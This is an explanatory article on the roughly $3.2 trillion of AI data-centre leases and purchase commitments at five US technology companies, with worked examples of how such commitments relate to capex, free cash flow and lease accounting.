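# Big Tech's $3 trillion in AI spending commitments

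## What did the October 2026 report say?

On 30 October 2026 Bloomberg reported that five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). The five are Alphabet, which owns Google; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; Microsoft; Amazon; and Oracle, a business software company that also rents out computing power. Bloomberg added up figures from the companies' financial filings to get the total. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the main numbers the same day in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web.

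The October total was about $3.2 trillion. It consisted of $1.3 trillion in leases that the companies had signed but that had not started, and $1.9 trillion in other orders, for things like equipment, buildings and energy. Alphabet had the largest share, at more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Meta followed with more than $800 billion, a little under half of it in data centre leases that had not started. Together, the two companies accounted for more than half of the total.

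The $3.2 trillion is the total of commitments at one point in time, not a budget for any single year. Some payments are due within months and others not for decades. Alphabet's electricity contracts, for example, run as late as 2054.

### What the companies are building, and why

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers, computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of the servers contain specialised chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Companies use them to train AI models and then run them for users. The chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so the building is only part of the cost. The operator also needs networking gear, cooling and a power supply, which at the largest sites reaches a gigawatt, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. S&P Global (2025) described one project of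 that size in Abilene, Texas. It is part of Stargate, an initiative in which Oracle works with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres for its own services and for cloud customers, which are businesses that rent computing power over the internet instead of buying their own machines. Demand from these customers is one reason hyperscalers build data centres. Alphabet's cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Whiting (2026) in *Alphabet Reports Strong Q2 With AI Momentum Driving Growth*. Revenue at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew 37%, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*.

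The companies also want the capacity for themselves. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July that AI was a profitable business in its own right and was also driving growth in search and other products. Meta's case for spending rests mostly on advertising. Its apps brought in $60.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and S&P Global (2026) credited AI-powered recommendations with holding users' attention better and making advertisements more effective. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in October that the company would keep "investing aggressively" in its core business and newer AI projects.

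### Orders, leases and cash

The October count is different from capital expenditure (capex), the measure companies usually give investors. Capex is the money a company spends in a given period on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined capex of about $650 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Some of these forecasts have since grown. Alphabet's was nearly $185 billion in February, as Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune, and had risen to between $195 billion and $205 billion by July, according to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, a Chinese news brief.

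A purchase commitment is a signed promise to buy goods or services that the seller has not yet delivered. Alphabet's commitments cover inventory and content licences as well as chips, data centres and power. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter guide to the companies' filings, defines capex as cash already spent and a purchase commitment as cash contracted but not yet spent.

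The leases in the October count have not yet commenced, which means that the tenant has signed but cannot use the building yet, often because the landlord is still constructing it. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares this to a family that has agreed to rent a holiday house for the next five summers. The family has made a real promise, but a list of its debts would include the mortgage and the car loan, not the holiday house. For a similar reason, most of the $3.2 trillion does not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets.

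Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. It is roughly what remains for paying dividends, reducing debt or saving. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported $32.23 billion of cash from operations and $19.84 billion of capex, which left free cash flow of $12.39 billion.

A hypothetical company illustrates how these measures relate. Its operations bring in $300 million of cash a year, and it normally spends $100 million a year on equipment. In 2026 it orders an extra $200 million of servers, which it will receive and pay for at the end of 2028.

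| $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capital expenditure | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Free cash flow | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Purchase commitment at year-end | 200 | 200 | 0 |

For two years, the server order appears in the notes to the accounts as a purchase commitment, so capex in 2026 and 2027 looks normal. When the servers arrive in 2028, the order becomes capex and free cash flow drops to zero. Adding the 2026 commitment to 2028 capex would count the same servers twice.

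Now suppose the company also signs a lease in 2026 on a hall to house the servers. The hall opens at the start of 2029, and the rent is $20 million a year for 15 years, or $300 million in all. At the end of 2026, a count like Bloomberg's would include $200 million of orders and $300 million of rent, for a total of $500 million. The company would pay for the orders all at once in 2028 and pay the rent gradually from 2029 to 2043.

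Many of the real commitments will never become capex. Electricity is a running cost, and so, in general, is computing capacity rented from another company's cloud. Such payments reduce cash from operations instead, and they make up a good part of some totals. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, lists cloud capacity from other providers first among the things its purchase commitments mostly cover. So the $3.2 trillion in the October count is not all capex still to come.

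### What the total mixes together and what it leaves out

The most basic caveat is that the $3.2 trillion count combines short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years, so dividing it by some number of years would give a misleading annual bill. Alphabet expects to pay $213.4 billion of its $924.4 billion in purchase commitments within 12 months, a bit under a quarter. Meta's leases start at various dates up to 2036, so the rent on some of them could run into the 2060s.

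The companies also disclose these figures differently. Where the price or volume in a long-term contract can vary, Alphabet counts the contractual maximum, while Amazon counts the minimum. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, but Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Sean concludes that the figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon "do not add". That seems a good reason not to rank the companies closely or read much into small changes. The differences matter less for the headline total, because Alphabet and Meta alone disclose nearly $1.9 trillion of orders and unstarted leases, and no plausible difference in method would shrink the five-company total to a few hundred billion.

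Some of the money is not for data centres. Meta's commitments include consumer hardware from Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include licences for content such as video. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, lists $7.7 billion of content licences at the end of 2025, which would be less than 1% of the company's present purchase commitments. These amounts are harder to separate out for the other two companies, because Meta's note does not give a separate figure for Reality Labs hardware and Amazon combines content with energy and software in a single line of about $95 billion.

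Other choices make the total too low as a measure of what the companies owe. Bloomberg left out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story. In the invented example, the total would omit the rent on buildings the company already occupies and any bonds it has sold. IT之家 also reports that Bloomberg took the figures for Microsoft's purchase and construction orders from the company's annual report for the year to the end of June, because Microsoft had not updated them. Microsoft's filing for the September quarter gives no total for purchase commitments, so Bloomberg's total leaves out anything Microsoft ordered over the summer.

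The October count probably excludes guarantees as well, because it covers only leases and orders. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes from Alphabet's October filing that the company has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of what other firms owe on data centres and power equipment. Alphabet would have to pay only if those firms did not, so it may never pay any of this.

### How much of the rise since July is real?

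In July 2026, Bloomberg had published a similar count that came to nearly $2.4 trillion. The October total of about $3.2 trillion is higher partly because it includes Oracle, which was not in the July count.

| | July count | October count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | The same four, plus Oracle |
| Total | Nearly $2.4 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Alphabet | About $900 billion | Over $1 trillion |
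| Meta | About $700 billion | Over $800 billion |

Taken at face value, the two totals imply growth of a third in three months. Commitments at the two largest companies, Alphabet and Meta, grew about half as fast, by roughly 16 or 17%. Alphabet's orders and unstarted leases came to $1.055 trillion at the end of September, about $150 billion more than in the July count, and Meta's came to $810 billion, about $110 billion more. Together they account for around $260 billion of the $800 billion increase. The remaining $540 billion or so must cover all of Oracle's commitments, plus any growth at Amazon and Microsoft. These sums are rough because both of Bloomberg's totals are rounded.

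Bloomberg's July figure for Meta, about $700 billion, seems to include leases signed after the end of June. At that point Meta had $628 billion of commitments, according to BTW Media, made up of $279 billion of leases that had not started and $349 billion of other commitments. It signed about $68 billion more of leases in July. If Bloomberg included these, part of Meta's growth after June was already in the July figure, and comparing the quarter-end figures would show a much faster rise, from $628 billion to $810 billion.

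The Next Web added another source of confusion in July by listing Amazon's $220 billion capex budget for 2026 alongside Alphabet's and Meta's commitments. The budget covers one year's spending and gives little indication of how much Amazon had promised to pay in later years.

Alphabet's largest jump came before either count. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company's purchase commitments, excluding leases, reached $811 billion at the end of June. 华尔街见闻 put the increase over the previous three months at nearly $500 billion. Alphabet added about $113 billion in the next three months, less than a quarter of the spring increase.

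## Why is most of the money missing from the balance sheets?

The balance sheet in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows total liabilities of $281.5 billion at the end of June 2026. Elsewhere, the report lists $811 billion of purchase commitments and $85.2 billion of rent on leases that had not started. Total liabilities include none of that rent and, in general, none of the purchase commitments.

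A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day, and US accounting rules do not treat every signed contract as money owed. If a company orders a machine for next year, neither side has done its part yet, so the company normally records a liability only when the machine arrives. The rule for leases follows the same logic. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, as saying that the hyperscalers "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability".

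Recording the contracts at signature would make the companies look more indebted for their size. Their reported net worth would stay about the same, because each new liability would come with an asset of similar value, such as the right to use a building.

### One lease from signature to rent

Under the US lease standard, ASC 842, a tenant records a liability when the lease commences, not when it is signed. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) describes commencement as the day the landlord hands over the building with the cooling working and the power on. Before ASC 842 took effect for listed companies in 2019, they could keep many leases off the balance sheet for the whole term. Now those leases usually go on the balance sheet at handover.

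Suppose a company signs a lease at the end of 2026 on a data hall that the landlord will build over the next two years. The rent is $100 million a year for 20 years, and the company pays it on the last day of each year, starting in 2029. The company could borrow for a similar period at 5.5% interest.

| Stage | In the notes | On the balance sheet | Cash paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature, end of 2026 | $2 billion of rent on a lease not yet commenced | Nothing | Nothing |
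| Construction, 2027 and 2028 | The same $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Commencement, start of 2029 | $2 billion, now listed with the leases that have started | A liability of $1.195 billion and a matching asset | Nothing |
| End of 2029 | $1.9 billion | A liability of $1.161 billion | $100 million |

Tenants sometimes pay part of the rent before handover. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet prepaid $835 million on leases that had not commenced, only about 1% of the $85.2 billion. A prepayment reduces cash immediately, and the company records it as an asset because it has paid for something it has not yet received.

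US rules also allow a company to keep a lease of 12 months or less off the balance sheet even after it starts. Alphabet signed a short-term lease in June 2026 with a commitment of about $5.8 billion, which it listed separately from the $85.2 billion.

Once the rent starts, its effect on free cash flow depends on the type of lease. A finance lease resembles a purchase, for instance by covering most of the building's useful life, while an operating lease is closer to an ordinary rental. Both create a liability. With an operating lease, the whole $100 million rent reduces cash from operations. With a finance lease, only the interest does, which would be about $66 million in 2029. The other $34 million counts as repaying debt, so free cash flow would look $34 million higher for the same rent. Meta removes this difference by including principal repayments on finance leases in its reported capex,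 according to BTW Media.

### Why $2 billion of rent becomes a $1.2 billion liability

The liability is smaller than the total rent because the company records the rent at its present value. At 5.5% interest, $100 million due in a year is worth $94.8 million today, since $94.8 million would grow to $100 million by then. The tenth payment is worth $58.5 million at commencement and the twentieth only $34.3 million. All 20 together come to:

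$100 million × (1 − 1/1.055²⁰) ÷ 0.055 ≈ $1,195 million

The other $805 million is in effect interest that the company pays for spreading the cost over 20 years. Of the $100 million it pays in 2029, $65.7 million covers interest on the liability and the remaining $34.3 million reduces the liability itself. The liability keeps falling until it reaches zero at the end of 2048. When the company signs in 2026, the same rent is worth even less, about $1.07 billion, because the payments are two years further away.

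Debt on a balance sheet does not include future interest either. A company that sells a $1 billion, 20-year bond at 5.5% will pay $55 million of interest a year and then return the $1 billion, for a total of $2.1 billion, but its balance sheet shows a debt of about $1 billion. Adding $2 billion of future rent to that debt would mix a figure that includes interest with one that does not. One could fairly add the $2 billion of rent to the $2.1 billion of bond payments, or the rent's present value of $1.2 billion to the $1 billion of debt.

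In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve gave a similar warning about its own count of the companies' commitments. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed called the undiscounted figures "not directly comparable" with debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the total a "potential maximum nominal value". Moody's comparison of $662 billion in leases that have not yet started with the companies' debt has the same problem, because the rent is undiscounted while the debt excludes future interest.

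At the end of June, Meta had $279 billion of leases that had not started, more than three times its $83.7 billion of long-term debt. If those leases all had the terms of the invented lease, they would become liabilities of about $167 billion, or twice the debt. On the same assumption, the $1.3 trillion of unstarted leases in the October count would become a little under $800 billion. These estimates only indicate scale, because the real leases run for anything from about a year to 30 years and their interest rates differ.

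Discounting reduces the recorded liability more for longer leases. At 5.5%, it takes slightly more than half off the total payments on a 30-year lease. Alphabet's existing leases have about eight and a half years left on average. At the end of June it had $24.3 billion still to pay on them and recorded a liability of $20.6 billion, only 15% less. The reduction was small partly because Alphabet used low interest rates, averaging 3.8% for operating leases. At that rate, the liability in the example would be $1.38 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

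Discounting matters less for orders for chips and other equipment, because the payments come sooner. Alphabet expects to complete most of its long-term supply agreements by 2030, and a payment due in four years keeps 81% of its value at a 5.5% discount rate.

### Orders for servers, power and cloud capacity

When a company receives servers it has ordered, it records the servers as an asset and the unpaid bill as a liability, which it removes once it pays. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had not yet paid for $29.1 billion of the property and equipment on its books, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. That is still very small next to $811 billion of purchase commitments.

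An order can affect the balance sheet before it is delivered. Under one multi-year purchase agreement, Meta had to set aside $5 billion in money market funds. The money was still Meta's asset, but Meta could not spend it on anything else and expects to get it back for general use once it has met its purchase obligations.

Electricity and cloud capacity work differently from leases because the buyer receives them gradually. The buyer generally records the cost as it uses the service, and at any moment it owes only for what it has used but not yet paid for. A 20-year electricity contract may therefore never appear on the balance sheet as one large liability. Lease commitments that are missing from the balance sheet now will appear there later, but much of the spending on power and cloud capacity never will, even though the companies will pay the bills.

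### How firm are the promises?

Meta describes its purchase contracts as "non-cancelable contractual commitments". In general, this means that Meta would owe the seller money if it withdrew, although the two sides can agree to change the terms. Meta leaves some looser commitments out of the figure. At the end of March 2026, it had also agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but this obligation may shrink if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. It also had renewable energy contracts lasting three to 25 years, which set no minimum volume and so gave Meta no amount to report.

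Alphabet's total, $811 billion in June, is broader. It described $707 billion of that as "fixed or guaranteed commitments" under contracts with more than a year left to run. The remaining $104 billion probably consists mostly of shorter contracts and open purchase orders, which suppliers have not yet filled. Whether a buyer can cancel an open order depends on the terms, and Alphabet's summary does not separate the commitments it could cancel. Alphabet also warns that some amounts "may change based on the expected timing of order fulfillment".

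In its June filing, Alphabet counted only the minimum when the price or quantity in a contract could vary, but its September total of $924.4 billion appears to use the contractual maximum. If Alphabet did change its method, some of the $113 billion increase over the summer may not come from new orders.

Alphabet's energy contracts generally include take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less. If a data centre has a minimum of 100 units of electricity a month and uses 60, the company still pays for 100. The contracts also include what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". The least a company could owe under such a contract is the termination fee or the remaining minimum payments, whichever is lower.

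Rent on a lease normally starts only after the landlord hands over the building, so a tenant would not expect to pay 20 years of rent on one that was never finished. Sean advises readers to look for conditions and exceptions in the lease notes because they often matter most. BTW Media points out that Meta does not disclose in aggregate what protection it has if a landlord delivers late. A lease is much harder to escape after handover. Alphabet's leases that have not yet started have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years.

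### Should likely renewals count?

American data centre leases traditionally ran for 10 to 15 years. The chips and other technology in an AI data centre typically last four to six years, so hyperscalers have been asking for shorter first terms with options to renew. The first term is often five years, according to GlobeSt, a property news site. Gonzales and his Moody's colleague Alastair Drake argue that short leases with renewal options can keep likely future rent out of the accounts.

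This is because a company counts a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Lichtenberg puts at a probability above 70%. Suppose the lease on the hall that rents for $100 million a year had a first term of five years and an option to stay for another 15. If there were a 60% chance that the company stays for all 20 years and a 40% chance that it leaves after five, it would pay $1.4 billion on average. But it would disclose only $500 million before the lease commences, and then record a liability of about $430 million. If the chance of staying were 80%, it would disclose the full $2 billion.

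A landlord may struggle to finance an expensive building against only five years' rent, so the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building's market value has fallen below an agreed level, the tenant pays the landlord the difference. The tenant records a liability for this guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Moody's notes that a tenant can be fairly likely to renew without being reasonably certain to, and so record neither the later rent nor the guarantee.

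Meta's lease on its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, starts in 2029 and runs for four years, with options to extend to 20, according to 董's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*. Lichtenberg puts the initial commitment at about $12.3 billion and the guaranteed value at $28 billion. Meta recorded no liability for the guarantee because it judged a payout "not probable". If the rent stayed at its initial level, 20 years would cost a little over $60 billion, so any count based on the initial commitment would leave out about $49 billion of possible rent.

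On the other hand, renewing the lease is optional, so Meta can leave Hyperion after four years and owe no rent for the other 16. If accounts had to include everything a company will probably buy, they would also have to include many years of wages and office supplies. The right to leave is valuable because a building designed for today's chips may not suit the next generation. If Meta recorded all 20 years of rent, its balance sheet would treat the lease the same as one it couldn't leave early.

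This is a good reason to exclude the optional rent but a weaker one to exclude the guarantee, which can make it expensive for Meta to leave. If Meta left after four years and the buildings were worth nothing, it could owe as much as $28 billion under the guarantee, more than twice the rent for the first term. That is unlikely, but the risk is greatest in a slump, when Meta would have most reason to leave and the buildings would be worth least. A range is therefore more informative for Hyperion than a single number. If Meta leaves, the total is $12.3 billion if the buildings hold their value and up to about $40 billion if they become worthless.

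Many of the newer leases are long. The $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July 2026 run for 18 to 20 years, so the disclosed amount already includes nearly two decades of rent. Moody's concern applies to only part of the total. Readers can't work out how large that part is, because Meta and Alphabet give only a range of lease lengths.

Moody's has said it may adjust its own measure of the companies' debt, "based on our expectation of likely cash outflows". That seems better than putting optional rent on the balance sheet. The accounts can record only what a company has to pay, and analysts can estimate for themselves what it is likely to pay.

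### Is it "hidden debt"?

In July 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt". *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) compared this to Enron, an American energy company that used separate legal entities to conceal debt before it collapsed in 2001. Stanciuc noted that today's arrangements are legal.

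The companies publish these numbers, so "hidden" is a poor description of them. Alphabet, for example, prints the total for leases that have not yet started directly below its table of future lease payments. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever*, notes that the practices are legitimate and that much of the money will move onto the balance sheets, especially as data centres open. Gonzales likewise rejected the idea that the hyperscalers had avoided a liability "through structuring". "Debt" is not quite right either, because a company that has ordered chips has not borrowed anything and would not normally owe the price if the supplier never delivered them.

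The comparison with Enron also doesn't fit most of these contracts. Ma's account of the Nikkei study mentions long-term purchases of chips and servers and leases with data centre operators. A company can sign either without setting up a special vehicle, although Stanciuc describes the money as tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles. Some data centre projects do use such vehicles, but according to Gil Luria, an analyst whom Stanciuc quotes, "Enron's crime was hiding them" rather than using them.

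Critics argue more convincingly that the commitments can burden a company much as debt does. Moody's calls the off-balance-sheet deals "debt-equivalent" because they will leave the companies with large rent payments for years. If revenue falls, a tenant with a 20-year lease still has to pay, just as a borrower does. The Fed is also concerned about guarantees that large technology companies give on behalf of weaker ones. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, these and similar deals may leave the large companies far more exposed to a downturn than their recorded liabilities suggest.

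The disclosures also lack detail. BTW Media points out that Meta does not break its lease total down by site or say how much computing capacity it will get. Meta's unstarted leases grew by a net $96 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the company does not say how much it added in new leases or how much it removed because buildings opened. Barr warned that this kind of opacity can make market selloffs worse, because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

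Some companies give more detail than others. Amazon splits the payments on its unstarted leases by year, so investors can see roughly when the money is due. Meta says only that its leases will start between late 2026 and 2036.

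## How do the five companies' figures add up?

Alphabet and Meta account for $1.865 trillion of the October count, which leaves about $1.335 trillion for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. 智通财经's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the count, gives separate totals only for Alphabet and Meta, so dividing the rest among the other three requires some estimation.

Amounts in the table below are in billions of dollars. "About" marks an estimate, and a dash marks a figure that reports on the count do not give separately. The lease figures for Microsoft and Oracle are older and come from a March 2026 Bloomberg analysis.

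| Company | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments | Date of figures in the count | Level a year earlier | What the purchase commitments include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 130.5 | 924.4 | 30 September 2026 | About 135 in total, of which 42.6 was leases | Chips, servers, inventory, energy and content, including open orders |
| Meta | About 390 | About 420 | 30 September 2026 | Under 90 in total in mid-2025 | Cloud capacity and consumer hardware, among other things; non-cancellable contracts only |
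| Microsoft | — (155 in the March analysis) | — | Leases: September 2026; orders: June 2026 | About 105 of leases | Purchase and construction orders |
| Amazon | — | — | Probably 30 September 2026 | — | Content, energy and software, among other things; no routine cancellable orders |
| Oracle | — (261 in the March analysis) | — | Probably 31 August 2026 | — | — |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | About 780 | About 555 | Mixed | — | |
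| All five | 1,300 | 1,900 | Mixed | — | |

The combined row for the other three companies is calculated by subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's figures from Bloomberg's totals. Those totals are rounded to the nearest $100 billion, so each of the two estimates could be off by $50 billion or more.

### Alphabet: $1.055 trillion

Bloomberg's July figure for Alphabet was $902 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. Alphabet's June filing lists three amounts that add up to $902.0 billion: $811.0 billion of purchase commitments, $85.2 billion of rent on leases that had not started, and $5.8 billion for a short-term lease it signed that month. So Bloomberg appears to take the amounts straight from the filing, without discounting them, and to include leases that are too short ever to reach the balance sheet.

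For September, the same method gives $924.4 billion plus $130.5 billion, or $1,054.9 billion. The short-term lease was due to start in the third quarter, so it has presumably left the list of leases that have not commenced.

Rijo puts Alphabet's commitments slightly higher, at $1.08 trillion. The company's backstops and guarantees can't account for the extra $25 billion or so, because they come to $98.5 billion and would bring the total to about $1.15 trillion. 信報's *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, lists them in addition to the more than $1 trillion.

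The gap is most likely explained by the rent still owed on leases that have already started, which Bloomberg leaves out and which was $24.3 billion at the end of June. It could also be explained by Alphabet's promise to invest up to $20 billion more in a private company if the company meets certain targets by 2030. Either amount would roughly close the gap, which is only about 2% of the total.

Alphabet's October total was nearly eight times that of a year earlier, which implies about $135 billion of commitments in September 2025. Its filing for that quarter lists $42.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, so its purchase commitments were probably a little over $90 billion. Since then the leases have roughly tripled and the purchase commitments have grown about tenfold.

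The multiple was higher in July, at more than nine times. The July figure compared commitments with those in mid-2025, when Alphabet had a little under $100 billion, while the October figure used a base that had already grown by a third or more. The lower multiple in October therefore doesn't mean that commitments have shrunk.

Leases are a small part of Alphabet's total, but they have started to grow faster than its purchase commitments. In the third quarter of 2026, leases increased by $45.3 billion, or 53%, while purchase commitments increased by 14%. That increase in leases was larger than the total of Alphabet's unstarted leases a year earlier.

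### Why did Alphabet's orders jump in the spring?

Alphabet's purchase commitments more than doubled in the spring, rising by nearly $500 billion from a little over $310 billion at the end of March. This was by far the largest quarterly change in the available figures.

Most of the increase probably came from long-term supply agreements, in which Alphabet reserves a supplier's future production of chips and other equipment. Alphabet attributed the "significant majority" of its $707 billion of longer contracts to these agreements but gave no exact share. If they made up at least four fifths, they were worth at least $565 billion, and everything else in the $811 billion came to at most $245 billion. Even if Alphabet had signed all of the other contracts during the spring, supply agreements would still account for about half of the increase. They probably account for much more, since Alphabet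 must already have had some energy contracts, content licences and open orders in March.

Alphabet's near-term spending plans changed much less. In July it raised its 2026 capex forecast by only $15 billion, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). The main change was how far ahead Alphabet had ordered. The $811 billion it has committed equals about four years of capex at the rate forecast for 2026.

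That comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because some of the orders will never become capex. The supply agreements cover equipment for Alphabet's own data centres, but also components for inventory, meaning goods it intends to sell. Alphabet sells systems built around its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI chip it designs, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. When it sells a TPU system, it records the cost of the chips as an expense against that sale. Alphabet does not split its commitments between equipment to keep and equipment to sell, so it is hard to know how much of the $811 billion was for future capex.

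Microsoft, Meta and Amazon disclose similar figures under different rules, so The Next Web's further claim that they had not disclosed a comparable figure is too strong. Meta's filing for the same quarter gave $349 billion of contracts besides its leases, and Bloomberg's July count included all four companies.

### Meta: $810 billion

Meta had $628 billion of commitments at the end of June and signed about $68 billion of leases in July, for a total of about $696 billion. Bloomberg's July figure of nearly $700 billion matches that total, so it almost certainly combines the two.

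Slightly less than half of the September total was leases, so leases probably made up $380 billion to $400 billion of it and other contracts $410 billion to $430 billion. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

| Date | Meta's leases not yet commenced |
| --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $104 billion |
| End of March 2026 | About $183 billion |
| End of June 2026 | $279 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $390 billion |

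The first of these figures comes from a summary of Bloomberg's March analysis by Particle News, a news aggregator. The March figure is the June figure minus $96 billion, the net growth in Meta's leases in the second quarter. On these numbers, the leases nearly quadrupled in nine months, growing by between $79 billion and about $110 billion each quarter.

Adding July's $68 billion to the June figure gives $347 billion, so the net increase over August and September was probably between $33 billion and $53 billion. Meta's other contracts grew by $60 billion to $80 billion over the whole quarter. These figures are changes in the amount outstanding, so Meta must have signed more than these amounts if it received deliveries or took over finished buildings during the period.

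Bloomberg put Meta's July total at more than eight times its level a year earlier, which implies less than $90 billion in mid-2025. The multiple is that high partly because the July total includes leases Meta signed after the quarter ended. The June total of $628 billion, which excludes those leases, would be at least seven times the earlier level.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle: about $1.3 trillion

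Earlier counts of the companies' leases offer a check on the remainder. In March, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put future lease commitments at the largest cloud companies above $700 billion. In early August, Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put them at about $1.09 trillion for the same five companies as in the October count. By the end of October, the total was $1.3 trillion.

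The March analysis gave $155 billion for Microsoft, $104 billion for Meta and $261 billion for Oracle, a total of $520 billion. That left at least $180 billion for Amazon, Alphabet and any other company that Bloomberg included. Alphabet's unstarted leases were probably between their September 2025 level of $42.6 billion and their June 2026 level of $85.2 billion. If the group included no other companies, Amazon had roughly $95 billion to $140 billion.

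Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would then have had between $510 billion and $555 billion of unstarted leases around the turn of the year. That total would have had to grow by about 40% to 50% to reach $780 billion by the autumn. This seems plausible, since Meta's leases nearly quadrupled over much the same period.

Subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's June leases from the August figure of $1.09 trillion leaves about $725 billion for the other three companies, or about $660 billion if Reuters included the leases that Meta signed in July. This also suggests that most of the increase had happened by the summer.

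The $555 billion of purchase commitments is harder to check. Amazon's line for content, energy and software alone accounts for about $95 billion. The July count, which included Microsoft and Amazon but not Oracle, allows a further partial check. Subtracting Alphabet and Meta from that count leaves about $790 billion of leases and orders for Microsoft and Amazon. If Oracle still had at least the $261 billion of leases it had in March, Microsoft and Amazon had no more than about $465 billion of the leases that Reuters counted in August. At least $325 billion of their July total would then have been orders. That minimum is well below $555 billion, which leaves room for Oracle's orders and some growth over the summer.

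The comparison with the July count implies that Oracle accounts for at most about $540 billion of the October count, unless Microsoft's and Amazon's combined commitments have fallen since. Oracle's March leases suggest a minimum of around $260 billion, although that could be too high if many of the buildings have since opened. Even the minimum is large for Oracle, which is much smaller than the other four companies.

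The three companies' figures are consistent with the remainder, but this check would not reveal an error of $100 billion, because rounding alone could produce a gap of that size. The reporting dates also differ. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its latest quarterly report at the time of the count probably covered the three months to the end of August. If the July count already used Microsoft's June figures for orders, those figures contributed nothing to the increase between the two counts.

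### Can the same capacity appear twice?

Adding up the five companies' figures could count some spending twice, because some of the companies buy computing capacity from other cloud providers that may also be among the five.

Suppose company A rents a data hall for $2 billion, orders $3 billion of servers to put in it and sells the use of them to company B for $6 billion. If the total includes both companies' commitments, the three contracts add $11 billion to it. Only $5 billion of that will go to landlords and equipment makers. B pays the other $6 billion to A, which can use it to pay the first two bills.

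All three promises are real, so the $11 billion total correctly measures what the companies have each agreed to pay. But it overstates what they will spend on buildings and equipment, because it counts the hall and servers twice, once at cost and again at A's selling price.

Meta's commitments may include this kind of overlap, since its description of them lists cloud capacity first. According to Particle News, Meta and Microsoft were reportedly in talks in March about taking capacity at the Abilene campus, after Oracle pulled back from expanding there. If either company rented computing power there from Oracle, the October count could include both Oracle's lease and the customer's contract with Oracle. If it instead rented a building that Oracle had given up, there would be no overlap.

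The size of the overlap is unclear. Meta has about $420 billion of contracts, equal to about 13% of the five-company total, but its purchases contribute less than that to the overlap because the contracts also cover other things. Purchases by the other four companies could add to the overlap.

### When does the money fall due?

In August, Axios noted that it was unclear how long the companies would take to spend a similar $3 trillion total. The filings partly show the timing, which differs a lot between orders and leases.

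The timing of Alphabet's orders is the clearest. At the end of September, 23% were due within 12 months, down from 25% in June. The remaining $711 billion is due after September 2027. If nearly all of this falls under supply agreements and content licences, and Alphabet still expects to complete most of those by the end of 2030, it will pay an average of just over $200 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030.

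That is about the same as its capex forecast for 2026, so the contracts Alphabet has already signed could alone keep its spending near the current level until the end of the decade. The comparison is imperfect because the contracts include inventory and energy, while capex also includes things Alphabet has not yet ordered.

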